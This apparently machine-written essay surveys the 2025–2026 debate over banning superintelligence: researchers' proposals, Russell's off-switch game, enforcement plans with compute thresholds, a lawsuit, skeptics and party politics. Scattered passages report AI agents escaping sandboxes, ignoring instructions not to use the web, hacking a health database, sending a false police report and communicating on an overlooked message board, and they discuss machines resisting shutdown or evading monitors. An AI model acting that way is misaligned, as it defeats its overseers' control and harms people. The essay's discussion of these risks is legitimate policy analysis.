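Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. One reason for his alarm is that digital minds can share knowledge directly, while people have to explain it in sentences. A thousand copies of a model can each study something different and then combine what they have learned by merging their internal numbers. He also thinks that any capable agent will find that more control helps it achieve its goals. The only good example he finds of something less intelligent controlling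 something more intelligent is a baby and its mother, and in August 2025 he suggested that developers try to build something like maternal instinct into AI. But evolution had millions of years to give mothers that instinct, and even so it sometimes fails.

Bengio blames agency, the ability to pursue goals in the world. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Such a system could also monitor other AIs and block any proposed action it judged too likely to do harm. In Hardin's release he says scientists must work out how to build systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether by their own misbehavior or through misuse. His design might be a safer way to get scientific answers. But companies are selling agents because customers want the work done,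 and a ban would have to keep those companies from turning a good predictor into an agent.

Russell thinks the usual way of building AI is wrong from the start. Give a machine a fixed objective and it has a reason to resist being switched off, because, as he likes to say, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want. In a 2016 paper, Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley used a simple game to show why that might help. Suppose that an action would be worth *u* to a person, and the machine doesn't know *u*. The machine can:

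- act at once, which is worth the average of *u*;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and let the person stop it, which is worth the average of max(*u*, 0) if the person allows only what would benefit them.

Waiting is never worth less than the other options. If *u* is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average, while waiting is worth 5, because the person blocks the action when *u* is −8. The machine therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone.

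This result depends on the person judging correctly and the machine being uncertain about *u*. A machine that was certain of *u* would gain nothing by waiting, even if it was wrong. Nobody has shown how to give a large language model the right kind of uncertainty and preserve it as the model becomes more capable. All three researchers' proposals support the statement's first condition, because they suggest lines of research that might one day satisfy it. They are also a reason to prefer a conditional ban to a permanent one.

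### Human dignity

Several religious leaders also signed. One was Johnnie Moore, an evangelical who was among Trump's earliest supporters, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The Future of Life Institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.) Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Walter Kim, another evangelical leader, said that a race without moral limits could undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering. Much of what they say repeats the safety argument and adds a moral judgement.

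The Catholic argument is more distinctive. Pope Leo XIV told his cardinals in May 2025, two days after they elected him, that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, who defended workers during the industrial revolution. He said that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". A month later, in a message to a conference on AI, he wrote that access to data, however extensive, isn't intelligence, which involves openness to the ultimate questions of life. In Catholic teaching, a person's worth comes from God and doesn't depend on ability. People express that worth through work, family and moral choice, and a society can violate it by treating them as useless. A superintelligence could lead a society to do so, even if it never harmed anyone, by making everyone's work and judgement unnecessary.

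If worth doesn't depend on ability, I think a cleverer machine can't take it away. People still play chess although computers have beaten the best players for decades. But employers and governments might treat people worse if they no longer need them, because they have often been better to people they needed.

But the argument doesn't lead straight to prohibition. In his 1891 encyclical, Leo XIII called for fair wages and workers' associations, not for the factories to close. The institute listed Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, among the signatories, but not Leo XIV. Benanti has long argued for "algorethics", by which he means designing machines that doubt their own judgement about human values and refer hard cases to people. This is close to Russell's idea. Benanti works on making machines ethical, and he evidently sees no contradiction in also supporting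 a ban on one that nobody can yet make ethical.

### Who would enforce it

Ball's main objection is that an authority strong enough to prevent superintelligence everywhere would itself be dangerous. Without a worldwide agreement, he argues, somebody will build it soon after it becomes possible. He called the statement counterproductive and said no concrete version of the policy would "feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with him. In Mowshowitz's summary, they leave only two choices: a superintelligence as soon as anyone can make one, or a global organization with almost unchecked power.

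Ball said that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had wanted superintelligence banned forever. He was worried by the words "until proven safe", because he couldn't see how the research would continue in practice. His concern makes sense because a conditional ban, unlike a permanent one, requires giving someone permission to study superintelligence, and whoever has that permission might be the first to build it. The objection surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the conditions were meant to appeal to people like Ball.

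The blogger Scott Alexander defended signing a public statement before designing the policy, because the statement lets people find out how many others share their concern. He also asked why Ball's imagined authority would be worse than doing nothing. Others pointed out that countries regularly ban unsafe products without a world government. They do this with medicines, for example, but an unsafe medicine sold in one country rarely kills people in another. A superintelligence built in one country might kill people elsewhere, so national bans would have to cover every country able to build one.

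Scher and colleagues have written the sort of plan Ball asked for. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The main limits in their draft don't depend on anyone recognizing a superintelligence. They apply to the computing used for training, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
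| Under 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Companies could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

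This limit answers the complaint that a ban can't be precise, but it would also forbid systems like R1, which is nowhere near superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and because algorithms keep improving. They admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

If superintelligence is near, concerns about power seem to favor prohibition. An inspector who can close a data center is less frightening than a government or company with exclusive control of a superintelligence, or a superintelligence that nobody controls. But if superintelligence is fifty years away or impossible, the inspectors would have powers they didn't need, and governments seldom give such powers back. Ball's objection is therefore strongest for people who doubt that superintelligence is near.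 Whether the two countries could check on each other is a separate problem.

### The price of waiting

A ban would also delay whatever good a superintelligence could do. Signatories usually reply that people can get the benefits from more limited tools. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wants controllable AI that helps people now. AlphaFold is evidence for their view, since DeepMind trained it with less than a hundredth of the computing that Scher and colleagues would allow. But ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, used 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just over their limit. A regulator could presumably make an exception for it, though exceptions can weaken a ban.

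The longer a ban lasts, the more it must lower the risk of extinction to save more lives than the delay loses. If superintelligence would end all death on arrival, sparing some 60 million people a year, each year of delay would have to lower the risk by about three quarters of a percentage point. Scher and colleagues think solving the problem could take decades, and a 30-year ban would have to lower the risk by about 22 points. Ending all death is an extremely generous assumption, though. If superintelligence prevented one death in ten, the 30-year figure would be about two points. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born, and including them would make extinction look far worse. So the lost benefits are a serious objection for someone who thinks the risk is around 1%, but not for Yudkowsky and Soares, who think it is far higher.

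### Asking a court for a halt

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking something close to a prohibition. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want one order to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, and another to stop them from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI. Seven weeks before the suit, the alliance's head, Brendan Steinhauser, had declined to endorse Sanders and Casar's ban.

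The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices they say are unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of the community.

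A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the groups argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. This argument might succeed, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023.

Much of the evidence in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. The lawyers quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they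 write. These statements are embarrassing for the companies, but a chief executive's guess doesn't prove that the harm is coming.

The incidents are much stronger evidence of harm than of catastrophe. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the lawyers cite agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge could find these to be nuisances and order the companies to prevent more of them without halting all frontier AI development. California courts have held companies responsible for a dangerous product before, making former lead paint manufacturers pay to remove old paint from homes, but by then lead had been poisoning children for generations. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, which predates the suit, reported that lawyers were skeptical about suing before disaster strikes.

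Even a complete victory would bind only these five developers, and the judge would still have to decide what "more capable" means, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't agree on. No court had ruled by mid-November. Narrower cases may get further. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Bot Mutiny notes another suit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down.

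## The case that superintelligence is the wrong thing to argue about

Racing, pacing and prohibition are all answers to the question of what to do about superintelligence. Some critics think that's the wrong question, for different reasons that people often conflate. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus argue that today's methods won't produce superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly, however capable it becomes. Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and James O'Sullivan argue that talk of superintelligence serves the companies that build AI and draws attention away from the harm it already does. Accepting one of these arguments doesn't require accepting the others. LeCun, for example, runs an AI company, and Narayanan compares AI to the industrial revolution in scale.

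### Whether today's methods are enough

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and in late 2025 he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to co-found AMI Labs. He expects machines to outdo people eventually, but not through large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn mainly from text. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, he was asked about superintelligence in February 2026 and replied, "Possibly not in mine," apparently meaning his lifetime.

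His main argument is that language models lack a world model, which is his term for the ability to predict what an action will do to the physical world. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) wrote up in April, he said a machine with a world model could use its predictions to plan. He thinks such a machine would have to learn from video and other sensor data. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes (16,000 waking hours at two megabytes a second), roughly as much as the largest language models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. But children who are blind from birth also learn how the world works, so the quantity of visual data can't be what matters most.

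LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes one token after another. If each token has a probability ε of making the answer wrong, and the model can't recover from a mistake, then an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be right less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but models can recover from mistakes by testing their work and starting again when it fails.

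One of LeCun's predictions failed within about a year. In January 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. His claims about machines that act in the world have held up better. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, from July 2026, he calls language models "completely useless, essentially" on data from industrial sensors, and says this is why nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere.

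Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks language models need help from symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules as an ordinary computer program does. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he says that the big companies have quietly begun to add such methods while saying publicly that scale is enough. In October 2025 Marcus called anyone who thought the current approach was close to AGI "delusional". He had made a prediction that was easier to check in May 2022, when he offered Musk a $100,000 bet against AGI by 2029 and listed five things that AI still wouldn't be able to do. Two of them were working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer could verify.

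### Mathematics as a test

The year's results in mathematics weakened the doubters' case. After the Erdős result in May, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude in July to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. Roytburg (2026) described the profession's reaction in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. OpenAI followed in September with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. Hundreds of other results from OpenAI followed in October.

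The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of one half. If this is true, a known formula gives the number of primes below *x* with an error not much larger than the square root of *x*. In August 2026, after Claude made progress on a related question, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, from the same month, called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

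They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. The proof is about 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and found every step valid. Marcus's 2022 list didn't include proving new theorems. His doubt that AI could handle formal proofs by 2029 already looks mistaken, though his doubt about the cook still stands.

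In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied, with good reason, that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people had spent years writing. Medicine and business have no comparable library. Marcus also complained that the proof ran to 250,000 pages, but that figure was Alpöge's joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as 60,000 pages, still far too long for anyone to read.

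Alpöge guided the model, but brilliant mathematicians had been guiding one another for 167 years without finishing a proof. Marcus compared the achievement to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and changed little outside chess. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had already called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in a statement that Scientific American quoted. He meant that his profession needed to discuss where to go next. Marcus's comparison is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people also use Claude to write software and draft letters.

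Some philosophers object that nobody has learned anything from the proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must give people insight. This is a serious point about what mathematics is for, but it does little to reassure someone who worries about machines that can solve problems people can't, because being unable to follow the solution is part of the worry.

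Marcus's best point is that a proof is either valid or not, so a company can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the ones that pass. Yudkowsky agrees about how this works but draws the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him saying that the same methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He adds that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. So the disagreement is largely about how much of AI research a machine can score. It can easily check whether a program runs faster or a model predicts text better, but not whether a research question is worth asking. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reported that expert reviewers had rejected the papers produced by agents that tried to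 do open-ended AI research.

Both men have shifted their positions. In October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI's new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or a clever trick with no use outside mathematics. He had sounded much more certain a year earlier. If labs are adding the symbolic tools he recommends, he may have been right that language models lacked them, but that is no longer a reason to expect the models to stall.

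LeCun told an audience in Seoul that month that AI only replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean report whose title quotes him calling AI domination science fiction). That exception is large, because AI research is mostly mathematics and software. He also said that AI will improve gradually, field by field, so no superhuman machine can suddenly appear and rule over people. LeCun has a stake in this argument. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, notes that he was raising $1 billion for his own approach while warning that his rivals were in a bubble. If AMI Labs succeeds, it will supply what he says language models lack, and people will have to consider superintelligence again.

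### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, rather than a separate species. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law, in which training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion takes longest, because people have to change their habits and organizations have to change their structure. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that air traffic controllers still depend on technology from the middle of the last century, although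 everyone can see the harm caused by the delay.

They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so society has many chances to influence its effects. They therefore wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a future breakthrough should affect whether people agree with them. By that standard, the Riemann proof is irrelevant to their argument, and evidence for or against it has to come from workplaces.

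That evidence mostly supports them. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that AI was expected to transform, and two years after ChatGPT's release they found no detectable effect on earnings or hours. Those figures are now old, but in November 2026 the economist Jason Furman still called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". AI use has spread much faster than the gains. Nearly 40% of American adults had tried generative AI by August 2024, though Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their original essay that it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

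A barrier to adoption can also fall quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first slower "thinking" model, hardly anyone who used ChatGPT for free was choosing one. GPT-5, released in August 2025, chose for them, and Altman reported within days that the share using thinking models had risen from under 1% to 7%. Narayanan and Kapoor count this in their favor, because the change came from work on the product rather than a more capable model. But a single company did that work and reached hundreds of millions of people at once, while electricity required new wires in every building.

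Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction already looks wrong. In a 2025 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to mislead them. A language model reduced their earnings more than human persuaders did, even though the humans earned a bonus for success. The stakes were small, but the people who were misled acted against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has held up better. In October 2025 the best human forecasters were still ahead on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, although the institute's trend line showed AI catching up around the end of 2026.

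Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds most about recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to it and that their framework would hold even if it happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and named self-improvement as a possible one. He wasn't very worried about it, because he thinks nothing a company does in its laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, he and Kapoor were starting a research organization, STABL, partly to measure how close self-improvement is.

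The revision matters because slow diffusion doesn't protect anyone from self-improvement. A new drug spreads only if regulators, doctors and patients accept it, but a company that builds a model can use it to improve AI research without persuading anyone else. The Hugging Face attack is also hard to reconcile with their account because it happened during a test, not after deployment. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI doesn't seem "particularly hard". They may be right about what is possible, but OpenAI overlooked its agents' message board even though it had strong reasons to control them.

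They answer that even a very capable system would need money, equipment and permission to act. Narayanan made this argument to a larger audience in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. It is a good reason to doubt that a clever machine would take over quickly, but a weaker assurance for the long term, because people are giving AI systems all three. STABL itself will study how to remove bottlenecks, for example by making drug trials faster, so that people get the benefits sooner. Some of the same bottlenecks slow the harms, so its founders want society to spend much more on resilience, the ability to absorb shocks. *AI is not normal technology*, a May 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity to wishful thinking, and its author admits to having the same wish.

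### Whom the talk serves

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, gives the fullest version of the political argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He argues that executives who warn of extinction make themselves indispensable, because if only they can build the machine safely, they need vast sums of money and little interference. He thinks they keep the date of its arrival "near enough to justify immediate massive investment" but far enough away to put off accountability. If the promise comes true, investors keep the profits; otherwise, the public is left with the data centers. Meanwhile, handheld devices direct Amazon's warehouse workers from shelf to shelf and monitor their bathroom breaks, and people in poor countries look at images of child abuse all day to train filters.

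Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist, made a similar case in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) responded to the alarm of September 2026 with a reading list for anxious friends. They repeat the book's claim that "doomers" and "boosters" are alike in believing that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI a vague term whose definition changes to suit whoever is raising money. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) makes the same criticism of "AI", a label that covers protein prediction, chess programs and chatbots, so that each gains credibility from the others. Trump's order, which renames all of them "Super Intelligence", is an example of the broad labelling she criticizes.

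In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements back to 20th-century eugenics and argue that the same hope of perfecting humanity now drives the pursuit of AGI. But an idea's origins don't show whether it is true, and the label groups Andreessen with people who want to outlaw what he funds. Their better argument is that engineers test a bridge or a drug for a stated purpose under stated conditions, which nobody can do for a system meant to do everything. They conclude that companies should build AI for defined tasks and stop trying to build AGI, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

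Capability results can't settle who benefits from talk of superintelligence, since a company might seek power by describing its product accurately or by exaggerating it. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that the trouble with hype is that it concentrates resources in the industry and takes decisions away from the public, not that it misdescribes AI. He therefore proposes political organizing rather than better technical education. Believing that AI will spread slowly doesn't settle the question either. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's label in a talk on AI in education. Calling a technology normal can make its spread seem inevitable, and a critic of AI in classrooms wants to dispute that inevitability.

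But the political critics also make factual claims, and some of these now look wrong. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", arguing that they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, turned the phrase into a joke that many readers took literally. Philosophers can debate whether Claude means anything by its proof, but anyone who took the phrase as a forecast of what models could do was wrong.

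O'Sullivan's evidence that governments neglect present harms is also weak. To show that they focus on future systems, he cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had already revoked in January 2025. He also cites the European Union's AI Act, though he admits that it tries to regulate present harms. Trump, Sacks and Huang all dismiss talk of extinction, but they haven't paid more attention to warehouse workers as a result. In an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reading about extinction didn't make members of the public less concerned about present harms.

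### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

The argument divided the American left in September 2026. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is important and deserves a lot of money. Leigh Phillips replied the next day in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026). He accepted that companies exaggerate, but objected to treating whistleblowers' warnings as sales pitches.

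The sales theory works reasonably well for a chief executive who is raising money, but badly for people who aren't selling AI, even though they may care about fame. Some of them, such as Hinton and Coxon, have quit. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before the AI boom, and he wants the product banned.

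LeCun, who thinks the fears are baseless, also rejects the theory that the warnings are a sales tactic. In the interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He attributed them to "paranoia" among effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation and has long worried about AI, and he called Amodei "deluded". Delusion and salesmanship are rival explanations, so a critic who uses both should say which applies to whom. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) is more careful, arguing that Amodei, Altman and Musk may well have selfish reasons for their warnings but that ignoring the warnings could still be catastrophic.

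The critics are more convincing about responsibility. Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), a Turkish article warning against the summer's AI hype, complains that phrases such as "rogue model" move the blame from a company to its product. LeCun makes a similar argument about the Hugging Face attack, which he calls "totally preventable" and blames on badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain the agents. He is less convincing when he says the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, because Phillips reports that they were explicitly told not to go on the web. But a company that builds something it can't contain is responsible for the result, whether the sandbox was badly designed or the agents didn't follow their instructions.

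This suggests rules that both sides could support. O'Sullivan would like developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and he is open to international limits on the most dangerous research. Amodei and the advocates of prohibition ask for similar measures. Outside inspectors could check a hiring system for discrimination and a model for signs that it evades its monitors. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent both kinds of harm. Phillips hopes that unions and government regulation can work together against the real dangers.

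The overlap is only partial. A cap on the computing power used for training would not help a warehouse worker whose scanner sets the pace. That worker might benefit from a right to appeal against dismissal by an algorithm, but such a right would not contain a swarm of hacking agents. Legislators with time for only one of these bills would still have to decide how likely superintelligence is.

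## How the positions cut across parties

American politicians divide less along party lines over superintelligence than over taxes or abortion. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rates every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) based on their votes and public statements. The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These averages hide a lot of disagreement within each party.

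On 15 September 2026, eight days before he unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence, Senator Bernie Sanders shared a stage in Washington with Steve Bannon, an architect of Trump's 2016 victory. Both demanded more human control over AI, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Bannon spoke after Sanders and praised his summary of the risk. But the two men want very different things done about it, as do most people who share their alarm.

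### Work, children and faith

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, talks mostly about workers and families. In late 2025 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed making large companies tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off because of AI. With Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, he proposed banning AI companions for minors, after parents told his subcommittee about children who had killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots. In December 2025 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed state laws that would let parents see what their children say to chatbots and let towns refuse data centers.

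Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, shares the worry about jobs but wants a much broader remedy. In March 2026 she and Sanders proposed a national halt to building data centers. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would keep the halt in place until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. According to Gizmodo, those laws would have to require government approval of AI systems before release, keep data centers from raising electricity prices, prevent job displacement and share the economic gains. Such a halt would be easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, but it would delay new computing capacity for hospitals and weather forecasts, and Congress might take many years to meet all the conditions.

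Some conservatives object on religious grounds. Hawley told a conference in September 2025 that transhumanism, the hope of using technology to transcend human limits, can't coexist with the American idea of the dignity of ordinary people. Bannon's show, *War Room*, has a transhumanism editor. Glenn Beck, a broadcaster and Latter-day Saint who says that rights come from God, has long warned that governments and corporations could use AI to manage people's lives. Bannon and Beck both signed the 2025 call for a prohibition. Beck has also launched an AI named after George Washington that draws on his collection of documents from the nation's founding, so he evidently objects to who controls AI and how far it goes.

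### Who gets to decide

Distrust of technology companies is probably the widest common ground. Bannon said in September that AI executives want to "socialize all the risk", including through bailouts, and keep the profits. Ocasio-Cortez had told a House hearing ten months earlier that the industry looked like a bubble and that Congress shouldn't bail it out. Sanders complains that a handful of the world's richest people have made nearly all the decisions about AI. Former president Barack Obama wants the public involved in those decisions, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports how he hoped to involve it. Someone could support public involvement and still want AI to go faster.

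On the right, the same distrust often takes the form of support for state governments. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for it. She admitted afterward that she hadn't known about the clause, called it a violation of states' rights, and said she would have voted no if she had known, which would have defeated the bill. Seventeen Republican governors also objected to the clause. DeSantis later called stripping states of this power a subsidy to big technology companies.

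On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Many of the 99 would have accepted some limit on state laws, so the vote is weaker evidence than often claimed that nearly everyone in Congress wants AI regulated. Ted Cruz of Texas, the clause's main champion in the Senate, had spent the previous days negotiating a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. He joined the majority after she abandoned the deal and he no longer had the votes. That December, Trump revived the idea with an executive order against state AI rules that he considered too burdensome.

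### Losing control of the machine

A smaller group is worried about superintelligence itself. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would require developers of the largest models to submit them to an Energy Department testing program before release, and would fine those who refuse at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization, which is an unusual option for a conservative Republican like Hawley to put in a bill.

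Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, go further with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new cabinet department has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, presents the bill as holding companies to their own promises, since OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each said they would halt or pause development if their safeguards fell behind. Several current AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

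Sanders and Casar define superintelligence surprisingly broadly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence, and a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale qualify. Hawley and Blumenthal used similar language but also required that the system be able to work autonomously toward broad objectives and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. If Casar wants to keep AI for medical research legal, adding those conditions would help.

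Former vice president Kamala Harris shares the fear of losing control but treats the companies more as partners. In September 2026 she called for federal oversight and international agreements. In Seoul on 14 October she said AI developers "have to be at the table" if there are to be any safeguards, and that "the window is shutting", according to *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (Shim, 2026). As vice president she had tried to broaden what counts as an existential danger, asking in a 2023 speech in London whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

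### Speed has friends in both parties

The White House wants to win the race with China, and most Republican leaders agree. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said in September that Congress would "potentially" need to set some guardrails, but ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose the race" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

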